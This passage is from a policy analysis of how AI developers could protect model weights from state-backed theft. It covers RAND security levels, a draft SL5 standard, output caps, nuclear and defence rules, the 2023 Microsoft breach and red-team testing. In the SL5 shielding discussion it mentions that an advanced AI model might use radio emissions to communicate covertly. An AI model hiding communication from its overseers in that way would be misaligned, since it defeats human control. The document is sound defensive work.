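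- **Buildings.** The standard adapts US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with shielding against radio signals, which is hard to add to a finished data centre.
- **Chips.** Designers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends on the separate main processor, and commercial chipmakers' threat models exclude physical attacks.
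- **Staff.** Employees fall into five sensitivity levels, with interviews of the candidate and references for the top two. A developer needs time to set this up, and it can't search government records as an intelligence agency can. The drafters doubt that private vetting is enough against a state.

All of this protects a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", which are even more isolated and hold the weights and the systems that need direct access to them. The main intended user is a developer whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. The drafters expect such a developer to get more value from its models' research than from selling access to customers, so it would lose less from isolation. A developer that still depended on customers would have to keep the models it sells outside the SL5 network.

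Even an isolated network can leak. RAND cites a count of 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. One expert told RAND that there were about 300 unintended connections a year on isolated Secret and Top Secret networks.

### Three of the controls

Control SC-7(10) calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit has to be low enough that an attacker can't copy the weights in an acceptable time, even if nobody notices the attempt. This works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that people need from it.

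The draft doesn't give a number for the limit, but a rough calculation shows how tight it might have to be. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the attacker needs only a tenth of that, as RAND advises developers to assume. To make the theft last five years, the enclave could send out only about 10 kilobits per second. That is roughly 300 tokens of uncompressed text per second for the entire enclave, which is very little for a company running thousands of AI agents. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or doing more of the work inside the enclave. The strong model could also send out only high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models would then carry out.

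Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a disk carried out of the building. This makes it hard to train one model across several data centres, which the drafters list as an open problem. Physical transfers also give a spy another way to get the weights out.

AC-3(2), dual authorisation, requires two people to approve sensitive operations. For operations on weights, at least one of them must have the highest clearance. The developer can split a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.

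A state might recruit both people, so NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating the duty. Suppose a developer picks two of its 20 custodians at random for each operation, and a state controls two of the 20. There are 190 possible pairs, so the chance that both spies are on duty for any one operation is about 0.5%. But after 200 operations, the chance that they have been paired at least once is about 65%. Rotation is likely to delay the spies, but the developer still has to catch them.

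SA-4, which covers purchasing, builds on RAND's work on side channels. Racks that process protected models in the enclaves need shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, across a wide range of frequencies. One of the drafters' reasons is that an advanced AI model might be able to use radio emissions to communicate secretly. They haven't decided whether developers need the full 100 decibels.

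### A data centre that only runs models

RAND's view of what is possible has changed since 2024. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that RAND says developers could build today with proven technologies. The facility would run finished models but not train them, which makes it easier to secure because much less inside it has to change.

The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. A diode on the incoming line lets requests in but lets nothing out. Answers must leave by another path, so the design also relies on formally verified protocols, which engineers have mathematically proved to follow their specification. Such a proof is strong evidence about the protocol, but it can't rule out a bribed guard or a mistake in the specification.

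The design gives up flexibility for security. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer that updates its models and software every few weeks and serves millions of people over the internet couldn't simply adopt it.

Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, is more cautious in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* about facilities for all of a frontier developer's work. He writes that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against the top operations of the most capable states. He proposes that the US government start with small pilots that run models, then build full-scale facilities for tens of billions of dollars. The pilots could also serve as emergency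 shelters for models found after training to be critical to secure.

The two positions are compatible. RAND thinks a developer could protect a finished model now if it accepted severe limits on how people use it. Nevo is asking for a facility where a company could also train models and keep improving them, and he doubts anyone will build one without government support.

### Weak points of the method

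RAND's scores are experts' estimates of how well attacks would work against an ordinary company with SL1 security. The experts did not score the chance that an SL4 system would stop an OC4 operation. The scores are therefore decent evidence that a developer needs some defence against an attack vector, but they don't show that the defences on RAND's list are sufficient. For that, RAND relies on the experts' general advice.

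RAND calls the measures estimated minimum requirements and suggests using them to find out whether a company's security consistently falls short of what experts expect. Failing the SL4 benchmark is therefore a good reason to doubt that a developer can stop a state, but passing is weaker evidence that it can. RAND extended the method from weights to algorithmic know-how in 2026 and called the framework "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive". The framework estimates what a company would probably need to stop a certain attacker, and leaves open whether the company should try.

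The experts disagreed most about state attackers. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, but at the higher levels, some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An average of such views may not describe anyone's opinion. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about whether limits on output, which are central to the SL5 Standard, work at all.

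Nearly half of the experts worked for frontier AI companies. They know the systems best, but their employers would have to pay for the controls. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were the ones likely to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. RAND publishes the disagreements and invites corrections, which is reasonable for a first attempt but doesn't settle who is right.

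Even if the benchmarks are correct, SL4 is expected to stop only "most" OC4 operations, and a state can try more than once. If a developer stops 90% of such operations, and each one succeeds or fails independently, it has about a 35% chance of stopping ten in a row. RAND warns that its scores are also for single operations and that repeated attempts are more likely to succeed.

RAND classes attackers by their people, time and money, so an attacker in the same class can do more as tools get better and cheaper. The definition of SL3 stays the same, but meeting it requires more. A developer that says it has reached SL3 should therefore explain whether it has checked its security against RAND's 2024 list or whether it could stop a crime syndicate today. RAND expected to have to correct its benchmarks, and wrote that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially.

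The hardest weakness to fix in a list of attack vectors is that states keep their best methods secret. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break ciphers, but the technique did not become public until the late 1980s. A list based only on public cases would have left it out. RAND therefore accepted some vectors on the testimony of several experts, but readers can't check it, and the experts may not know about the newest methods either.

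RAND assumes that it may be underestimating the threat and favours defences that don't depend on knowing the attack in advance. A cap on output slows a thief regardless of the flaw used to get in, and if an unexpected attack gets through one layer of defence, the others may still stop it. This is probably the best approach available, though nobody outside the intelligence services can say how large the safety margin needs to be.

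Finally, someone has to decide whether a developer meets the standard. Under the US rules for intelligence facilities, government officials approve the building. Thiergart and colleagues assign this decision to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, and list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance.

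## How do nuclear, defence and infrastructure rules set the attacker, and do they work?

Thiergart and colleagues would let a developer's own security chief decide whether it meets their standard. In some other industries, governments make part of that decision. The US nuclear regulator describes the attackers that a power plant must be able to defeat. The US Department of Defense chooses controls against state hackers for its most sensitive contractors, under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. British regulators use the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) to set higher targets for infrastructure that faces stronger attackers.

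A company can't satisfy these rules by planning for a weak attacker, the way the hypothetical developer A did in its SOC 2 examination. But there is little public evidence that companies that comply can stop a state, and nuclear operators aren't required to defend against one.

| | US nuclear plants | US defence contractors at CMMC Level 3 | UK infrastructure under the CAF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
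| Who defines the attacker? | The nuclear regulator | NIST, for the Department of Defense | Regulators and government, with advice from an intelligence agency |
| Does the definition include states? | No | Yes | In broad terms, for the more demanding targets |
| Who chooses the controls? | The regulator for much of the physical security, the operator for most of the cyber security | The department | The operator |
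| Who checks? | Government inspectors, partly through mock attacks | Government assessors | Regulators or independent reviewers, often starting from a self-assessment |

### The attacker a nuclear plant must defeat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States. The NRC says its rules have included design basis threats since 1979. One describes saboteurs who want to release radiation and applies mainly to power plants. The other describes thieves who want material for a bomb and applies to a few fuel facilities.

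The two descriptions are almost identical. In eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* (the eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations), the attackers have:

- military training, a willingness to kill or die, and enough knowledge to find the right equipment;
- the ability to attack as one group or several, through one entrance or many;
- help from an insider, who may only pass on information or may disable alarms and join the fight;
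- automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents;
- vehicles on land and water, including vehicle bombs.

The rule also lists an internal threat and "a cyber attack", with no further detail on either. Members of the public can learn a lot about the gunmen a plant has to stop, but they can't tell whether the hackers are amateurs or a signals intelligence agency. The NRC gives operators more detail in restricted documents, so an inspector may have a clearer standard than the public text.

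The current version dates from 2007. In a vote on it published by the NRC, a commissioner explained that the threat consists of features "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend". The NRC therefore considers the defenders' abilities as well as the attackers', which gives it a reason to leave out a plausible attacker that is too strong for a private guard force.

### Cyber plans at nuclear plants

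The cyber rule, eCFR's *§ 73.54 Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires an operator to provide "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyber attacks "up to and including the design basis threat". It covers the systems that support safety, security and emergency response. The operator identifies which systems need protection, writes a plan and submits it to the NRC for approval. Inspectors can examine the detailed procedures and analysis behind the plan.

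Like SOC 2, this leaves most of the controls to the operator. The important differences are that the operator doesn't choose which attacker to defend against and that a regulator reviews the plan before accepting it. A SOC 2 auditor with a copy of the NRC's restricted documents would have a much firmer basis for rejecting a weak plan.

NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to revise the agency's security rules, reports that no plant has ever notified the NRC of an incident under the rule for cyber events. Operators have used other reporting channels instead, so the lack of notifications under this rule doesn't show that there were no incidents.

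King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, writes in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* that early cyber inspections produced many findings, as expected with a new requirement, and that compliance then improved. He therefore proposed inspections every three years instead of every two, while acknowledging that the NRC might take longer to discover problems that operators miss. His evidence is about how well plants comply with their plans, which doesn't show how they would fare against a skilled intruder.

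### Mock attacks

The NRC has better evidence on physical security because it holds force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to reach and disable a plant's vital equipment while the guards try to stop them. Both sides use laser gear instead of live ammunition. US law requires the NRC to hold these exercises at least once every three years, imitate the design basis threat as closely as practicable, and mitigate conflicts of interest that could affect the results.

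Until this year, the NRC's team leader rated each plant's performance as effective, ineffective or indeterminate. An ineffective rating meant that the protective strategy had failed, and it was the NRC's most direct evidence that attackers could win. Yet King reports that it led only to a "green" finding, the mildest category, used for problems of very low safety significance. The plant still had to correct the problem.

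This makes the published statistics hard to use. *NRC's 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings* (Tabirian, 2016) reports that the NRC carried out 242 security inspections in 2015, 22 of them force-on-force, and that 136 of the 138 findings were in the lowest categories. If the NRC rated failed exercises then as it did more recently, several plants could have lost their mock battles and the findings would still look mostly minor.

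The NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the Commission chose to disclose that an inspection had taken place and had led to findings, but to withhold the findings themselves. This is sensible, since a list of weak points would help an attacker. But it means that the public has to trust the NRC's judgment, much as readers of a SOC 2 report trust the auditor's.

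The exercises are also a small sample. If attackers of the prescribed strength would defeat a plant one time in five, the plant would still have about a 51% chance (0.8³) of winning three exercises in a row. With one NRC exercise every three years, that would be a perfect record over roughly nine years.

The programme is now changing. King recommended dropping the words "effective" and "ineffective" because they had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. Time-outs and simulated effects can also distort the result, so a plant may lose for reasons that wouldn't apply in a real attack. King proposed letting operators write the scenarios if they wished. The NRC would still select the targets, routes and attackers' attributes, and approve the final script.

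The Commission accepted these changes in April, as Safford reported in *Staff Requirements* (2026). After the current three-year cycle, the NRC will stop running its own exercises and instead observe one run by the operator. It will also move away from providing the mock attackers. NRC staff have until June 2028 to present a plan for the transition.

King's paper describes two more changes that could make the exercises easier. The industry is developing a scoring method that would limit how many of the design basis threat's attributes the mock attackers can use at once. The exercises would also omit some tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entry through narrow, unattended openings in a security boundary. NRC inspectors would assess those openings in other ways.

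The case for the changes has some merit. Guards may learn more from an exercise if nobody is protecting a score, and many other industries practise for emergencies without a pass mark. But the exercises will no longer show directly whether the plant could defeat the attacker in the rules. King conceded that people might see the oversight as less independent and the operators as less accountable. He also estimated that the whole package would cut inspection effort by 41% to 48%, and a regulator with fewer hours on site has to rely more on what operators tell it.

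### Is "high" assurance higher than "reasonable"?

The NRC treats "high assurance" as no stronger than "reasonable assurance" in nuclear safety, although the phrase sounds stronger than the "reasonable assurance" of a SOC 2 report. The NRC's manual quotes a 2016 decision in which the Commission told its staff that high assurance "is equivalent to 'reasonable assurance'" when deciding how much regulation is appropriate. In *Modernizing Security Requirements*, the NRC adds that staff should not apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality.

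The agency now proposes to replace "high" assurance with "reasonable" assurance in six places in its security rules, including the cyber rule. Operators licensed under its new rules for advanced reactors can already choose a version of the cyber rule that uses "reasonable", *§ 73.110 Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems* (eCFR). The cyber rule for older plants still used "high" in July 2026. The change was apparently not final by late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the president's order to reform the NRC.

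Accountants also describe reasonable assurance as high, so comparing the adjectives tells us little. The important difference is that the nuclear rule requires protection against threats "up to and including the design basis threat", while a SOC 2 auditor assesses controls against the company's own commitments.

The same proposal would give operators more freedom over controls without changing the design basis threat. For example, a plant would no longer have to keep at least ten armed responders, and could decide how many it needed to defeat the attackers. It could also rely on police or other armed responders from outside the site, though relying on them entirely would need the NRC's approval. The NRC describes the present rules as decades old and too prescriptive. It expects net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

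A regulator can keep the same attacker in its rules and still require less protection if it redefines a successful attack. Operators must now protect against significant damage to the reactor core. The proposal would instead require them to prevent a release of radiation above a set dose. Edwin Lyman objects in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* that this would allow terrorists to cause accidents worse than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. He also doubts that local police can replace trained guards on the site.

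### Enemies of the United States

In the 1960s, an opponent of the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida argued that its design should account for a possible attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, disagreed. In 1967 it issued a rule that is still in force, NRC's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*. The rule does not require licence applicants to include measures for "the specific purpose of protection" against such attacks. According to the full text in CustomsMobile's *§ 50.13*, an enemy can be "a foreign government or other person". A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

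The NRC has kept this policy, repeating the exemption in its 2026 rules for advanced reactors, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *§ 53.110*. Its security proposal also refers to the design basis threat's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors".

An AI developer could cite this as a precedent. It could argue that the government shouldn't expect a software company to withstand a foreign state when it doesn't expect that of a nuclear operator, whose failure could spread radiation over a city. The developer could add that it has no army, no access to most secret intelligence and no legal power to strike back.

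However, the exemption makes sense for nuclear plants partly because the government defends them in other ways. The armed forces guard the country's borders and airspace, and a state that bombed a reactor would risk a war. Weight theft is espionage, which states routinely commit without starting wars, so the threat of retaliation is much weaker. American agencies may warn a developer about an intruder, but they don't run its network. If developers had the same exemption without an equivalent public defence, nobody would be responsible for stopping the most capable thieves.

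A legal distinction between terrorists and foreign enemies is also hard to apply during an attack, because guards can't tell who sent the attackers. The NRC therefore describes what the attackers can do, and a plant that can stop a well-armed terrorist group can probably stop some small teams of foreign commandos too. Investigators may also need months to work out who was responsible for a hack, so a rule for AI developers would work better if it specified a level of attacker capability, such as OC4, than if it included or excluded "states".

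The nuclear precedent therefore supports dividing the work between developers and governments more than it supports excusing developers. A private company can cap outgoing data, restrict access and separate its networks, whoever the thief is. Only a government can provide secret intelligence, check an applicant against its records or punish another state. Nevo's proposal for government-backed facilities and Rosen's call for more sharing of classified threat assessments both fit that division.

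### Defence contractors and CMMC Level 3

The Department of Defense asks more of some private companies. Foreign intelligence services have stolen weapons designs and other sensitive information from its contractors for years, so it has to deal with state hackers itself. CMMC Level 3 is for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information on the most critical programmes. The department has estimated that about 1,500 of the roughly 220,000 companies in CMMC will need Level 3.

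A contractor seeking Level 3 certification must first obtain Level 2, for which an accredited private assessor checks 110 requirements from NIST's SP 800-171. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from NIST's SP 800-172 (2021). Government assessors check these every three years.

NIST wrote SP 800-172 to defend against advanced persistent threats, and expects these patient, well-funded attackers to get past some of the defences. The requirements are meant to limit the damage an intruder can do and let the organisation keep working during an attack, as well as make systems hard to penetrate. One requirement is threat hunting, in which staff search for intruders who have set off no alarm.

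Like NIST's main catalogue, SP 800-172 has blanks in many of its requirements. The department filled in some for its contractors and left others fairly open.

| Requirement | What NIST left blank | The department's choice | What the contractor still decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security operations centre | Its hours | 24 hours a day, though staff may work remotely or on call | How many staff it has and how skilled they are |
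| Incident response team | How quickly it can deploy | Within 24 hours | What the team can do when it arrives |
| Penetration testing | How often | At least once a year, and after significant security changes | How much time and money the testers get |
| Isolation of systems | Physical, logical or both | Any of these | Whether to use a separate network or a partition in software |
| Transfers between security domains | The method | "Secure information transfer solutions" | Almost everything about the method |

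The department's numbers make compliance easier to check, but they don't always determine how strong the defence is. Two contractors could both satisfy the isolation requirement, one with an entirely separate network and the other with a well-configured software partition. Only the first would meet RAND's SL5 for most weights. Developers A and B raised the same problem, but it is milder here because both contractors have to say that they are defending against a capable adversary.

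The department also left out 11 of NIST's 35 requirements, including dual authorisation and enhanced staff screening. Both would be useful against a spy inside an AI developer, so a developer that copied Level 3 would need to add them.

A contractor can obtain a conditional certificate when it meets only 20 of the 24 requirements, but it must meet the rest within 180 days. Some requirements, including the operations centre and the response team, must be in place from the start, but penetration testing is not one of them. This concession is reasonable if the alternative is delaying an important contract, but a reader should check whether a certificate is conditional.

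"Advanced persistent threat" covers a wide range too. A small team of government hackers and a top-priority OC5 operation would both count, although RAND assumes the second could have a budget of up to $1 billion. The department has estimated that a larger contractor might spend around $21 million on one-off engineering to reach Level 3. That could buy a good defence against many state operations, but it probably would not stop the best ones.

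Nobody outside the government can yet judge how well Level 3 works. The department began putting CMMC requirements into contracts on 10 November 2025, mostly as self-assessments. Under its schedule, the second phase began on 10 November 2026 and brought in Level 2 certification by outside assessors. The department can already require Level 3 in particular contracts, but the phase that generally requires it doesn't start until November 2027.

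The best evidence for CMMC is how badly the previous system worked. Contractors used to attest to their own compliance, and in 2019 the department's inspector general found that the ones it audited had not consistently put the required controls in place. This is a good reason to use outside assessors, but it doesn't show whether a contractor that passes can keep out a foreign intelligence service.

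Level 3 could directly affect AI developers, because Congress told the department in the 2026 defence authorisation act to build its new security framework for AI on existing ones such as CMMC. If the department does so, it will have to decide whether requirements for protecting documents are enough for model weights, which must stay in the memory of running machines while thousands of people use the model.

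### Outcomes with an attacker attached

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes the CAF for organisations that provide essential services, such as electricity, water and transport. Like the trust services criteria, the CAF is principle-based. Version 4.0, from August 2025, contains 41 outcomes under 14 principles. One outcome is that an organisation robustly verifies and authorises everyone who gets access to important systems, but the organisation decides how to do this.

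Assessors judge each outcome using "indicators of good practice", which resemble the AICPA's points of focus. The NCSC warns against treating these indicators as a checklist. For many outcomes, the assessor can choose "achieved", "partially achieved" or "not achieved", so the result contains more information than a single clean opinion.

The main difference from SOC 2 is that someone outside the organisation chooses a profile, which sets the rating the organisation must reach on each outcome. The British government uses two profiles for its own departments. Broadly, the baseline profile is for common attacks by less capable adversaries, and the enhanced profile is for organisations that more capable attackers are likely to target. A regulator could accept "partially achieved" on threat hunting from a small water company and require "achieved" from the operator of the national grid.

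The CAF shows that criteria can specify which attacker a company must defend against and still let the company choose its defences. If developers A and B had to meet an enhanced profile, A couldn't exclude state attackers by rating them as unlikely and accepting the risk, because the assessor would compare A's controls with a target that A had not chosen. The regulator wouldn't need to list controls for AI developers, so B could use a cap on outgoing data where another company might prefer a sealed room.

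The CAF has a further advantage because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The NCSC's experts can use secret knowledge of how states attack to adjust the CAF's outcomes without revealing the source. RAND's researchers had to rely on public cases and what their interviewees would tell them.

But the published profiles describe attackers only loosely, without figures like RAND's for staff, time and money. The claim that a given set of ratings would stop a given kind of attacker also rests on the NCSC's judgment, part of which is secret, so outsiders can't check it. Organisations often assess themselves before a regulator reviews them, which gives them some chance to rate themselves too generously.

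Independent reviewers examine central government's results. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that these reviews of 58 critical government IT systems had found significant gaps, including weaknesses in basic controls. The government was going to miss its goal of making its critical functions resilient to cyber attack by 2025.

These results suggest that the assessments are informative, since they often find that the government's own systems have failed. The audit can't show how the systems with good ratings would perform against a state. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends the rules for essential services to large data centres, so regulators may soon have to decide which attackers a data centre that hosts an AI company should be able to stop.

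### How a state read officials' email

Replacing SOC 2 with a longer, stricter list of controls would not necessarily keep out state-linked attackers. The US government already has such a list for cloud services. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a provider must put in place hundreds of controls from NIST's catalogue, and an outside assessor tests them before the government authorises the service. Microsoft's email service had both this authorisation and SOC 2 reports in 2023, when a group with links to China broke into it.

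The attack, which began in May 2023, worked as follows:

1. The hackers obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. A token is a digital pass that shows a user has already logged in.
2. They used the key to forge tokens.
3. A flaw in Microsoft's software made it accept tokens signed with the consumer key for work accounts as well.
4. The hackers read email at 22 organisations. Their victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

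The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, investigated the intrusion and reported in March 2024 that it was preventable. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and considered the company's security culture inadequate.

Microsoft had some of the controls but hadn't followed through on them. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but didn't. It had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys by hand after this caused a major outage, and it had no automatic system to replace them or to warn staff about old ones. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, whoever stole it couldn't have used it. The Board found that other large cloud providers had stronger protections of this kind.

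The list also had gaps. The control on managing cryptographic keys in NIST's catalogue leaves a blank for the organisation's detailed requirements, so an assessor could confirm that Microsoft had a process for managing keys without asking whether a consumer key could open a government mailbox. The key also belonged to a system for personal accounts, which an assessment of the government service may not have covered. A SOC 2 examination could have missed the key for the same reason.

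FedRAMP's baselines weren't designed around an attacker like this one either. The program sorts services by how much harm a breach would do, not by how capable the intruder is likely to be. In mid-2023, FedRAMP was only starting to replace the 2013 edition of NIST's catalogue. NIST had warned that that edition's baselines did not address an advanced persistent threat inside the organisation, among other situations, and it expected organisations with that problem to add further controls.

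Of these explanations, the failure to retire the key seems the most important, because retiring it would have been enough by itself to prevent the attack. The Board couldn't establish how the hackers got the key. Microsoft originally suggested that they had found it in data from a system crash, but later acknowledged that it had no evidence for this. We therefore can't say which control would have stopped the theft of the key, only which ones would have made the stolen key useless.

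A review that started from the attacker might have done better. Reviewers who asked what an intelligence service could do with a stolen signing key would have had a reason to check how old the keys were and which accounts they worked for. This is easy to say in hindsight, though, and reviewers with a hundred such questions might not have reached that one.

The way the attack was discovered supports the idea, though. In June 2023 the State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to mailboxes, which Microsoft had missed. They noticed it because they had written their own alert and had detailed logs that came only with a more expensive licence. Many other victims didn't have those logs. The department had expected capable intruders and paid for defences beyond the standard package.

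AI developers have similar keys. A signing key is tiny compared with a model's weights, so a cap on outgoing data does not protect it. If the key can produce a valid administrator login or unlock encrypted weights, a state may want to steal it first.

Microsoft has since moved its signing keys into better-protected hardware and automated their replacement. It also gave more customers the logs that had helped the State Department, at no extra charge. But in January 2024 it discovered that Russian intelligence had got into some senior executives' email, starting from an old test account that lacked a second login factor, a safeguard on almost every list of basic controls.

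The Board recommended that FedRAMP re-examine old authorisations and conduct special reviews after serious incidents, and that NIST update its catalogue to reflect attacks of this kind. In March 2025 FedRAMP launched a redesign called 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. These checks should make it easier to spot a control that has stopped working, such as a key years overdue for replacement, but they don't by themselves specify which attacker the controls must stop.

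In January 2025, before the Board could see how this turned out, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members. They had been investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Most of what outsiders know about the failures at Microsoft comes from the Board's report, because neither the FedRAMP authorisation nor the SOC 2 reports had revealed them.

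## Can resistance to a state attacker be tested?

The State Department found the weakness in Microsoft's email service only because real spies had used it. A company can look for such weaknesses earlier by paying people to attack it. Financial regulators in Britain and the EU have arranged test attacks on banks for years, and laboratories that evaluate secure hardware use a points system to rate how strong an attacker a product can resist. AI developers could borrow both methods. Neither can prove that a state would fail, but a single successful test would show that a state could succeed. AI agents are also making attacks much cheaper for both testers and thieves.

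### Attacks on banks

Many companies with SOC 2 reports already pay for penetration tests, in which outside specialists look for weaknesses in a system. Typically the company picks the system, the testers have a week or two, and the security staff know about the test in advance. These tests can find serious flaws, but they don't simulate any particular attacker.

A threat-led test is an authorised attack on live systems that imitates a particular real adversary. The Bank of England launched a scheme for such tests, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes the tests compulsory for financial firms that regulators select, normally at least once every three years. The schemes differ in detail, but a test goes roughly like this:

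1. The bank and its regulator agree which important functions to test, such as payments. Only a few people at the bank know about the test.
2. An intelligence firm studies which criminals or states are likely to attack the bank, how they work, and what they could learn about it from outside. It turns this into scenarios, of which the EU rules require at least three.
3. Testers carry out the scenarios against live systems while the bank's defenders do their normal jobs. Under the EU rules this lasts at least 12 weeks.
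4. The attackers and defenders go through what happened together. The bank then writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator follows it up.

If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them what the EU rules call a leg-up, such as a login that a real attacker might have obtained with more time. This saves months and lets the bank find out whether its inner defences work, but the test no longer shows whether the outer defences would have kept a real attacker out.

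A scheme like this would make it hard for the hypothetical developer A to ignore states. A would still pay the intelligence firm, but the firm would have to start from evidence about real attackers, and a regulator would monitor the process. The tests can also cover outside suppliers that support an important function, whereas SOC 2's carve-out method lets a company exclude them.

A DORA test has no pass mark. The regulator attests afterwards that the test followed the rules, so a bank whose attackers reached every target can get the same attestation as a bank that stopped every attacker.

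British regulators publish summaries of what CBEST testers find, without naming the banks. The weaknesses are mostly ordinary, such as poor passwords, passwords stored where an intruder can find them, accounts with more access than people need, badly configured or unpatched systems, too few barriers inside the network, and slow detection. Banks already have policies on all of these, and auditors check them. The summaries leave out how often the testers reached their targets, so an outsider can't use them to estimate a success rate.

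The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs comparable tests outside banking. In early 2023, its team imitated a state's hackers and attacked a federal agency without notice, to measure how long the team could stay on the network (CISA, 2024). The team got in, and that agency's defenders did not notice for about five months.

CISA spent about three months on another test, at a critical infrastructure organisation that had asked for it. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* says the team got in through a back door that an earlier security tester had left. The organisation's security staff had also identified a weakness, but its leaders gave it low priority because they misjudged how likely an attacker was to use it and how much harm would follow. A SOC 2 auditor might well have accepted that decision as a reasonable assessment of risk.

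Threat-led tests can't imitate everything a state does, because the testers have to obey the law and keep the bank running. TIBER-EU tells banks that their contracts with testers should prohibit blackmail, threats and bribery of employees, all of which an intelligence service might use. A leg-up can partly make up for this. An AI developer could give the testers a real engineer's account, tell them to steal a dummy file as large as the weights, and see how far they get. That would show how much damage one recruited engineer could do, but not how hard it is to recruit one.

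### Points for an attack

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards and network equipment. Evaluators look for attacks that work against a product and score how much each one requires of the attacker. The score, called attack potential, is the sum of points for five factors.

Here is the general scale, with a hypothetical attack on a sealed device that holds a model's weights and decrypts them only inside itself.

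| Factor | Scale | Hypothetical attack | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | From 0 (up to a day) through 7 (up to two months) and 10 (up to three) to 19 (more than six) | Two months | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical information | A restricted design document | 3 |
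| Access | 0 for unlimited, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult | Three weeks with the device | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several kinds of bespoke equipment | Specialised laboratory equipment | 4 |
| Total | | | 24 |

The total determines how strong an attacker would need to be, and therefore which attackers the product resists.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Product resists attackers up to |
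| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 9 | Basic | No rating |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20 to 24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

At 24 points, the attack requires an attacker with High potential, so the device resists attackers only up to Moderate. The rating depends on the easiest successful attack. If this one took three months instead of two, its total would be 27, and the device would get the top rating, provided no easier attack worked.

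This is much closer to what a customer needs than a clean SOC 2 opinion. Evaluators who disagree about the device can argue about whether the attack takes two months or whether a thief could get the design document.

But the scale doesn't go high enough for states. An attack that takes more than six months and needs experts in several fields already scores 27 (19 + 8), even with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment. An OC4 operation has a year and 100 people. An operation that a leading cyber power considers routine could therefore defeat a device with the top rating. The maximum score is 57, so there is room for more bands above 25, but they would be hard to calibrate because outsiders have seen few attacks of that kind.

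Evaluators can also score only the attacks they know about, and RAND's list has the same limit. The rating covers the device, not the administrator who can order it to release its contents.

### What does a failed attack prove?

Suppose a developer hires three teams to steal a dummy copy of its weights, and all three fail. If the campaigns are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the formula for the auditor's sample of 25 approvals gives the highest plausible *p* at 95% confidence:

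*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

So three failures are compatible with a system that such teams would beat 63% of the time. This is an upper limit, not a best guess. Someone who began by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely would now expect the next team to succeed about 20% of the time. Still, bringing the limit down to 10% would take 29 failures in a row, and at one test every three years that would take more than 80 years. (The NRC's mock attacks on nuclear plants have the same problem.)

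Real campaigns probably aren't independent either, since testers learn from one another and may all overlook the same weakness. If all three teams were bound to succeed or fail together, they would count as one, and the limit would be 95%.

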